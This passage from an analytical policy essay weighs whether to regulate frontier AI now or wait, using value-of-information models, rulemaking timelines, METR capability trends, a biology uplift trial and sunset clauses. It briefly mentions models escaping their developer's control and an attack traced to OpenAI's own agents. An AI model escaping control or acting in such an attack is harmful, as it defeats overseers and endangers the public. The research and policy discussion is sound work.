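Which row applies depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before a product reaches the market.

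This is the best theoretical argument for delaying a rule that would slow deployment, since the rule would also slow learning. But the planner in the model stops the technology as soon as she sees harm, and no federal agency has general authority to stop the use of a frontier AI model. The argument therefore favors leaving deployment alone at first while making sure someone can intervene later. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an opinion article, recommends more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

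The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. In the formula, learning can never quite double the highest acceptable probability of harm. If the damage is a thousand times the benefit, learning raises that probability from 0.1 percent to 0.19 percent. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have recent precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A regulator could still learn a good deal about catastrophes from use if near misses are much more common than disasters. The break-ins of July 2026 provided this kind of information, though they were not a deliberate experiment.

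### Testing on a few users first

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only proper way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote him and ask how many people a developer should ship to first. They assume that a test on n users produces information with probability

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. The first users therefore teach the most. If α is one half, a test on 1 percent of κ has a 10 percent chance of producing an answer, and a test on 25 percent of κ has a 50 percent chance. The harm to other people grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can be worthwhile even when a full release is not.

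The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the immediate cost of adding one more user. In the model, developers overestimate this ratio because they ignore most of the harm to other people and underestimate the rest. They therefore choose larger tests than a social planner would, and afterwards release some products that the planner would withdraw.

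A tax can't easily correct this. If the government charges developers for harm after it occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases anyway. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism, but only if the government knew what each developer really believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should decide whether a product can be released immediately or needs a limited test first, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator can do this without knowing the developer's beliefs.

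Testing makes sense only if the developer can reverse the release, because a test is useful only if it can inform a later decision. A company can end a test of a model that it runs on its own servers, but not of one whose weights it has published. The case for making the test mandatory rests on the developer's private optimism and the harm the developer ignores. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of a voluntary test. Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. The project shows that such tests are practical, but the theory predicts that developers left to themselves will still release too much afterwards.

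Their conclusion supports an early rule. The regulator learns because the rule requires a test and entitles her to the results, so she would lose information by delaying it. The rule might slow a product's release, but only when the product's risks are uncertain enough to justify a test.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and evidence about which it is comes both from use, as the scale increases, and with time. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is keener to proceed than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how keen it is.

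Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive cap on the technology's scale. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the firm herself with only the evidence she has by then. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax, but can never exceed it.

They prove that no other policy, including any tax, gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. The firm might know only what the regulator knows, and in that case she can't do better than running the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof shows that the cap never does worse. If the firm goes right up to the cap, the regulator gets the path she would have chosen. If it stops short, it has either seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Since the firm is keener than society to proceed, any reason good enough to hold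 it back is good enough for society too.

A second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to her policy, which matters because an agency can't promise that its successors will keep a policy they would rather replace. A policy is time-consistent if she never reaches a point where some replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against at least one. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent policy that offers the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty about the firm.

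Both theorems depend on the firm being better informed and more eager than the regulator. They support slowing the technology with a rule that stays in force and changes with the evidence. They don't establish how low the cap should be, and a cap set high enough would never bind. The guarantee covers only what the regulator doesn't know about the firm. She still needs her own probability that the technology is bad, and if that probability is far off, the cap will be wrong too.

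Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs a binding limit yet. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They dated that version of their paper 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Delay that pays for safety research

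So far, learning has meant finding out how dangerous a technology is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers research that makes the technology safer, and supposes that nobody knows how productive the research will be. In the model, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

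[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger of operating the current model, and k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger one. If the company slows down, it spends longer exposed to the first danger and eventually makes all the same moves to stronger models. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

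The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay no advance in capability by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up. The numbers follow a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

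Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can ensure that the model meets both the ceiling and the deadline.

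Under one policy that can keep them, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can retrace the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it gives the rest to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

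The result depends on early safety research continuing to protect later, stronger models, and on the regulator being able to rule out very low productivity. It supports slowing the technology, provided that the company uses the time well. If all the computing power serves customers during a pause, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate. If the company instead moves its capability research budget into safety, knowledge grows at more than twice the usual rate. Merely deferring a rule produces neither kind of pause, because the company in the scenario continues at full speed with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research.

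The same scenario shows why months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. Although catastrophe is likely overall, there is a 71 percent chance that the first 15 months pass without one. An agency counting those months would feel safest just before the danger peaked. They would be more informative under the constant rate of arrival that Acemoglu and Lensman use. The scenario is more alarming than most forecasts, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. But the danger could be concentrated near the end even if it were much smaller.

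### When the signal can be wrong

None of these kinds of learning would give an agency certainty in two years. Suppose the agency in the invented example instead receives a signal that is correct 80 percent of the time, whether the risk is high or low. The other figures stay the same, with a 0.4 probability of high risk, a $6 billion cost and a $20 billion benefit if the risk is high.

The signal indicates high risk with probability (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44. The true probability of high risk is then 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73 percent, and the agency issues the rule. If the signal is reassuring, the probability falls to about 14 percent and the agency does not. Before any deduction for harm during the wait, waiting is worth

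(0.32 × $20 billion) − (0.44 × $6 billion) = $3.76 billion

Acting now is worth $2 billion, so learning is worth $1.76 billion, compared with $3.6 billion with a perfect signal. The agency loses more than half the value of learning because it sometimes issues a useless rule and sometimes fails to issue a useful one.

A signal that is only 60 percent accurate is worth nothing to the agency. A reassuring result would lower the probability of high risk only to 30.8 percent, still above the 30 percent at which the rule's benefits equal its costs. The agency would adopt the rule whatever the result, so it has no reason to wait for the signal.

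| Accuracy of the signal | Probability of high risk after a reassuring signal | Value of learning | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $3.60bn | 3.60% |
| 90% | 6.9% | $2.68bn | 2.68% |
| 80% | 14.3% | $1.76bn | 1.76% |
| 70% | 22.2% | $0.84bn | 0.84% |
| 60% | 30.8% | $0 | 0% |

The last column gives the break-even q, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait if the risk is high, under the same assumptions as before. At 80 percent accuracy, the agency should act now if it thinks that chance is above 1.76 percent. Below about 61 percent accuracy, waiting is the worse choice if there is any expected harm.

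Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds a similar pattern using signal detection theory, which studies how to make decisions from unreliable evidence. A regulator can block an innovation, allow it, or wait and monitor it. Waiting is best when the expected costs of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing it are not too far apart. If the evidence can't distinguish a dangerous innovation from a safe one, waiting is never best.

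The value of a signal also depends on the agency's initial probability of high risk. If the incidents of 2026 raised that probability from 40 to 57 percent, as in the earlier calculation, a signal with 80 percent accuracy would be worth only $0.46 billion. The signal would have to be more than 76 percent accurate to be worth anything, because the agency would need stronger reassurance to abandon the rule.

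### What would change the agency's mind

As in Pindyck's pollution example, only good news could change the agency's decision, and it would have to lower the probability of high risk from 40 percent to below 30 percent. That would require an observation at least 1.6 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high.

Two years without a catastrophe would qualify only if a dangerous technology had at least a 36 percent chance of causing one in that time. Few people who think the risk is high would expect a catastrophe so soon, so their critics can't refute them by pointing to two years without one.

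It would be more persuasive if testers tried hard to make much more capable models escape their limits or help with a weapon, and failed. The agency would need to know how hard they tried, what access they had, and whether the results would hold for the next generation of models. Developers run many of these tests themselves and can decide how much access to give outsiders.

Evidence that safety research was keeping up would also help. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of that research removes. To enforce the pacing rules in the model, a regulator would have to observe how a company classifies its computing power or which AI model it uses for its own research. A ceiling would require outside assessors to judge the hazard itself. The companies hold most of this information.

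Investigators also depend on developers' records, as when OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. State officials may learn something from enforcing frontier-safety statutes, but they will learn more about whether developers follow their published plans than about how dangerous the models are.

Developers also have more reason to publish reassuring results than alarming ones. Suppose they run a test with 80 percent accuracy but withhold half of the alarming results, and the agency can't tell a withheld result from a reassuring one. If they publish no alarming result, the probability of high risk falls only to 30.8 percent, so the agency would still issue the rule and the two-year wait would be worth nothing. A duty to report every result would restore the $1.76 billion value of learning.

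That figure is the most the agency should pay for such a duty if it has already decided to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds a similar condition for companies adopting AI, that a pilot beats waiting only when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The reports might cost little compared with the $6 billion rule, since developers already hold the results. But the FRONTIER Act would create both the federal reporting duties and the safety duties, so if Congress postponed the bill to learn more, it would also postpone the reports.

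## Capability growth and the time a rule takes

In the invented example, the agency waits two years and then issues its rule immediately. Few federal agencies finish a large rule that quickly, and frontier models keep changing while an agency writes one. Some people conclude that the agency should start sooner because the danger is growing, while others conclude that it should wait because a rule written for today's models will soon be obsolete.

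### How long federal rules take

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* has the largest sample, covering 361 economically significant rules that agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. It measures the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation, to final publication. The median was 401 days. Nearly half of the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years.

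*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports a much longer figure from a much smaller sample. GAO picked 16 significant rules finished between January 2006 and May 2008 and asked the agencies when work on each had begun. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over a year, those from the Department of Transportation just over three, those from the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and those from the Food and Drug Administration seven. GAO warned that the sample didn't represent all agencies or all rules, and that the starting dates were the agencies' best estimates.

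Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, found in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than average. Those that began with an advance notice, an extra round of public comment before the proposal, took 4.4 years. Economically significant rules overall averaged 2.4 years, according to *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health news item on the study, but those finished in 2016 took 3.8 years.

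These figures conflict less than they seem to. A few very slow rules raise an average but hardly affect a median. GAO also counted from when officials began work inside the agency, which can be long before the public listing. The Cato sample includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal or earlier listing, and excluding them raises the median to 440 days.

A frontier AI rule could fall almost anywhere in this range. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or new subjects usually take longer, but that a statutory deadline or a push from management can speed them up. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank banking law in 2010, and agencies had finished 61 major rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would give a new office less than half the Cato median time.

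Even after publication, major rules are subject to a 60-day delay before they take effect, as GAO notes, and companies usually get further time to comply. An agency with good cause to skip the proposal can save months, but for frontier AI, Congress would first have to pass a statute.

### How fast the models change

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

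Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are from January and are approximate, because METR corrected an error in its method that March. By November the usual figure was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

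The following table shows how many times the horizon would double while an agency wrote a rule.

| Time to write the rule | Doublings at 196 days each | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (FRONTIER Act deadline) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 401 days (Cato median) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.4 years (Public Citizen average) | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 4 years (GAO average) | 7.5 | 12 |

Twelve doublings would turn a one-hour task into a 4,096-hour task, about two years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But even at the slower rate and the Cato median, the length of tasks that models in use can do would quadruple between the time the agency began the rule and the time it issued it.

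Other measures show fast growth too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4.2 months under a stricter standard of 80 percent success. It also found that recent models had beaten the earlier trend on its own hacking tasks.

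Progress inside the companies may be faster than it appears from public models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

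That estimate is fragile. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. An agency that relied on published results would have the same problem, and would also be basing its judgment of the danger on older models than the companies were using.

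### Where the measures run out

By May 2026, METR's tests had become too easy for the best models. Since then, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. A better model can't score much higher than one that already passes nearly every test, so the chart may stop showing progress when an agency most wants to know about it.

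METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update, states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models were weaker on the tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

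METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the time humans took on tasks, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

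Even if AI time horizons double at a reliable rate, the doublings aren't equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

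Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts mislead for a more basic reason, which is that test designers choose tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons. At 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR accepts part of this criticism because its own studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

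### A trial that aged before publication

Information about AI risk can go out of date while researchers are still collecting it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful experiments on the subject, which tested whether chatbots help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

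The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They weren't told which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

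Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55) and tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

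The trial was weaker than its size suggests because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Their participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, which has a software horizon of 101 minutes according to METR. By publication, METR had measured a successor, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Software scores don't measure skill in biology, but the comparison shows how much the models had improved in the meantime. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier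 models.

Some of the trial's findings will probably stay valid longer than others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a better model might not do. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because people learn things from watching someone handle cells that they can't learn from text. A more capable chatbot wouldn't necessarily change that. An agency could still rely on the trial for its findings about beginners, while treating its estimate of AI's effect as specific to 2025.

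Ageing of this kind reduces the value of waiting. Suppose the agency in the invented example commissions a test that is 90 percent accurate about the models it covers. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that, by the time the agency decides, models have changed so much that the result is no better than a coin toss. Overall, the test is right only 70 percent of the time (half of 90 percent plus half of 50 percent). On the earlier figures, the value of learning falls from $2.68 billion to $0.84 billion.

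### Growth in the running example

The break-even calculation assumed that the danger stayed constant. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that if the risk is high, the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.5 percent and rises continuously, doubling every year. Over T years, the chances add up to

0.5 percent × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2

This ignores compounding, which makes little difference to totals this small. After two years, the total is about 2.2 percent, compared with 1 percent if the danger were constant. It reaches the 3.6 percent break-even after about 2.6 years instead of 7.2, assuming the value of learning doesn't depend on how long the wait is.

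| Yearly chance of catastrophe, starting at 0.5 percent | Total after two years | Time to reach 3.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.5% | Never |
| Stays constant | 1.0% | 7.2 years |
| Doubles every two years | 1.4% | 3.6 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.2% | 2.6 years |
| Doubles every six months | 5.4% | 1.7 years |

If the danger doubles every year, a two-year wait that settles the question is still worthwhile, though the net gain falls from $2.6 billion to $1.4 billion. If waiting would give the agency only an 80 percent accurate signal, the break-even is 1.76 percent. The agency should then wait if the danger is constant and act now if it doubles every year.

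None of the rows comes from METR's charts, because a doubling of capability doesn't imply a doubling of risk. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but nobody has shown that the chance of a catastrophe does too. Risk could grow more slowly if safeguards improve along with the models, or if the hard part of an attack happens away from the computer, as the biology trial suggests. It could also stay near zero for years and then jump when models gain a particular ability, such as escaping their developer's control.

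METR judges capability and risk separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, links the two more closely. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. He may well be right that faster progress makes the risks grow faster, but he doesn't say how much faster, which the agency needs to know.

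### Starting early because rules are slow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. An agency facing this dilemma can decide whether to act or wait without conclusive evidence. In the invented example, it needs only enough evidence to judge whether the probability of high risk is above or below 30 percent.

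Because a rule takes time to make, the case for starting early is stronger than it appears in the table. Suppose a rule becomes binding one year after the agency begins work. If the agency waits two years to begin, the rule protects the public starting in year three instead of year one. The public suffers whatever harm the rule would have prevented in between, when the danger is greater than it is today.

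If the danger is constant, the lead time makes no difference, because the chance is 1 percent over any two years. If the danger doubles every year, the chance over the relevant two years is about 3.1 percent with a lead time of six months, 4.3 percent with a year, and 4.6 percent with the Cato median of 401 days. The break-even is still 3.6 percent, so if the lead time is longer than about nine months, the agency should begin now even though waiting would settle the question.

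The agency can also shorten the delay without giving up the chance to learn. Writing a proposal takes staff time, but it doesn't commit developers to spending $6 billion. Officials could draft the rule, take comments and study the risk during the same two years, and then decide whether to issue it. Some companies would start preparing as soon as they saw the proposal, which would create some irreversible costs, but most of the spending would still wait for the final decision. Much of the argument for waiting therefore applies to issuing the final rule, and is a weaker reason to delay drafting it.

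With yearly doubling and a lead time of 401 days, there is about a 0.8 percent chance that the harm occurs before even a rule begun today could bind. Neither starting now nor waiting would prevent that harm, so it shouldn't count as a cost of waiting.

### Waiting because rules go out of date

Rapid capability growth can also be an argument for waiting. An agency that had written detailed tests for the models of mid-2025 might now be making developers check for the wrong things. Companies would still have to pay for the tests, and officials might defend them out of habit. On this view, if the agency would soon have to replace the rule, it should wait and write a better one.

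To include this cost in the example, suppose that, if the risk proves high, the agency has to rewrite an early rule after two years and companies must spend half of the $6 billion again. The expected extra cost is 0.4 × $3 billion, or $1.2 billion. This raises the advantage of waiting from $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion and the break-even chance of catastrophe from 3.6 to 4.8 percent. With a lead time of 401 days and yearly doubling, waiting is then slightly better again.

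A rule also prevents less harm as it ages. Suppose the rule prevents a quarter of catastrophes at first, but its effectiveness halves every year as developers change their methods. If the danger doubles every year, the rule prevents the same amount of harm each year. Waiting two years would then cost $1 billion, as if neither the danger nor the rule's effectiveness had changed. So growth in the danger raises the cost of delay only to the extent that it outpaces the rule's decline.

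The obsolescence argument has a serious weakness, because if models keep changing at the same pace, a rule written in 2028 will go out of date as quickly as one written in 2026. Waiting helps only if the agency expects progress to slow or expects to learn how to write a rule that lasts. Otherwise, the same argument would apply every year and justify delaying the rule indefinitely.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends mostly on what it contains. Lists of tests and numerical thresholds become outdated quickly. For example, a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model while staying below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Duties to report serious incidents, protect model weights or let assessors see internal results would mean much the same for a model ten times as capable, as would a duty that applies only when a model reaches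 a stated capability. These lasting duties are also among those that would give the agency better information.

The other consideration is how much early spending a revised rule would waste. A developer that hired security staff and set up incident reporting for the first version could use both under the second. If a revision cost companies nothing extra, the risk of obsolescence would not add to the cost of acting now. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that biosecurity policy has to adapt as new evidence comes in. Gibson and Tang, two Harvard Kennedy School researchers, treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and ask policymakers to monitor the results and be willing to reopen their decisions. They also think that the possibility of near-existential harm justifies erring on the side of caution. On this view, fast change is a reason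 to make a rule easy to revise rather than a reason to postpone it.

### What forecasters disagree about

An agency choosing between these arguments would want to know how fast AI will improve over the next few years, but well-informed people disagree widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people) less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

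Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' data. He notes that influential forecasts predict AI systems will do tasks next year that would take a person years, and says that real work inside OpenAI is falling further behind those forecasts every month. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. METR's finding and Naam's could both be true if AI speeds up research considerably on well-defined tasks but still fails at long, messy ones.

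If Naam is right, the danger probably belongs in one of the slower rows of the table, and a two-year study could be worthwhile. If Mowshowitz is right, waiting two years would be reckless, but an ordinary rule might not help much. An agency that began in December 2026 and matched the Cato median would publish its rule in January 2028, and the 60-day delay would push the effective date into March. By then, if capabilities grow as fast as Mowshowitz expects, the models the rule was meant to control would already have built their successors.

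## Sunset clauses and mandatory review

If fast-changing models are a reason to make a rule easy to revise, the agency can write the date of its next decision into the rule. A sunset clause ends a rule or statute on a set date unless someone renews it. A mandatory review requires the agency to reconsider the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force unless the agency changes it. Both provide the main benefit of waiting, which is that the agency can decide again once it knows more, and the rule protects the public in the meantime.

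Like repeal, neither instrument gives back money that developers have already spent. A second decision can save only the spending that comes after it.

### What a second decision is worth

The invented rule costs $6 billion and yields $20 billion if the risk is high, which has a probability of 0.4. Suppose now that companies pay $2 billion at the start, $1 billion more before a review at two years, and $3 billion after it. If the review reveals the truth, and the agency continues the rule only when the risk is high, the rule is worth

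−3 + 0.4 × (20 − 3) = $3.8 billion

A permanent rule is worth $2 billion. A rule that expires if the risk proves low is worth $1.8 billion more, because it has a 60 percent chance of saving companies $3 billion in later spending.

Waiting is still worth more if no harm occurs during the wait, because it also saves the first $3 billion when the risk proves low. But its advantage is only $1.8 billion over a rule with a perfect review, compared with $3.6 billion over a permanent rule. On the earlier assumptions about the size of a catastrophe and how many the rule prevents, the break-even value of q (the chance of a catastrophe during the wait if the risk is high) falls from 3.6 to 1.8 percent.

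Real reviews go wrong in two ways. Let f be the probability that the rule continues although the risk is low, and g the probability that it expires although the risk is high. Wrongful continuation wastes the last $3 billion, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 3 × f, or 1.8f. Wrongful expiry forfeits a net $17 billion, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 17 × g, or 6.8g. In billions of dollars, the rule is then worth

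3.8 − 1.8f − 6.8g

A permanent rule is the case where f is 1 and g is 0. If f is 0, the advantage over a permanent rule disappears when g exceeds about 26 percent. If f is one half, it disappears when g exceeds about 13 percent. The values of f and g in the table are invented, as are the dollar figures.

| Arrangement | f | g | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 0% | 0% | $3.8bn |
| Sunset clause, dependable renewal | 10% | 5% | $3.3bn |
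| Mandatory review that seldom changes anything | 80% | 2% | $2.2bn |
| Permanent rule | 100% | 0% | $2.0bn |
| Sunset clause, undependable renewal | 10% | 30% | $1.6bn |
| Rule that always expires | 0% | 100% | −$3.0bn |

In this example, a cursory review does little harm because it leaves the public with something close to a permanent rule. A sunset clause that can't be reliably renewed is worse than never revisiting the rule.

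The limit on g also tightens as the stakes rise, so a rule that guards against a worse catastrophe needs a more reliable renewal process. If the rule yielded $200 billion in the high-risk case, wrongful expiry would cost 78.8g, and a g of 2.3 percent would cancel the benefit of being able to stop. These figures assume that an expired rule never comes back. If the agency could restore it within weeks, a lapse would cost much less.

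Money already spent also affects whether the agency should keep the rule at the review. Before issuing the rule, the agency needed a probability of high risk above 30 percent to justify spending the full $6 billion. At the review only $3 billion remains to be spent, so the agency should continue the rule if the probability is above 15 percent. To lower its probability from 40 percent to below 15 percent, the agency would need evidence about 3.8 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high. Before the rule was issued, a ratio of 1.6 would have been enough to decide against it.

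A signal that is right 80 percent of the time barely meets that standard. If an agency followed it, f and g would each be 20 percent, and the rule would be worth $2.08 billion, $80 million more than a permanent one. At 90 percent accuracy, the rule would be worth $2.94 billion. With mediocre evidence, then, the agency should nearly always renew the rule, and the sunset date adds almost no value.

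### Whether agencies carry out their reviews

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 contains the best-known general duty to review rules. Within ten years of publishing a rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small businesses or other small organisations, an agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made about it, whether it duplicates other rules, and how much technology has changed. The rule remains in force whatever the agency concludes, even if it never does the review.

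Section 610 probably would not apply to a frontier AI rule, because the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties fall on a handful of large companies. Congress or the agency would have to create a separate review.

In 2007 GAO examined retrospective reviews at nine agencies, which had completed more than 1,300 since 2001. Reviews required by statute mostly ended with no change to the rule. Reviews that agencies chose to conduct led to changes more often. Leaving a rule unchanged can be the right decision, but it also takes the least work for an agency that wants to meet the requirement and move on to other work.

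In January 2011, President Obama issued Executive Order 13563, directing agencies to plan reviews of significant rules that might be outmoded, ineffective or too burdensome. GAO reported in 2014 that more than 90 percent of the 246 analyses agencies had completed led them to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text.

The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that an agency would seriously reconsider a rule it liked, even though it is much better than the earlier record. The agencies had picked the rules, and they had good reason to pick ones they already wanted to change. Many of the changes cut paperwork and didn't depend on any measurement of whether the rule had worked. The older finding on compulsory reviews is probably a better guide to f, and it suggests that f is high.

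Some reviews do change important rules. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation in 2010 and found few real examples of what they called "planned adaptation", in which a program commits in advance both to revisiting a policy and to producing the knowledge needed to revise it. Their leading example was air quality regulation under the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

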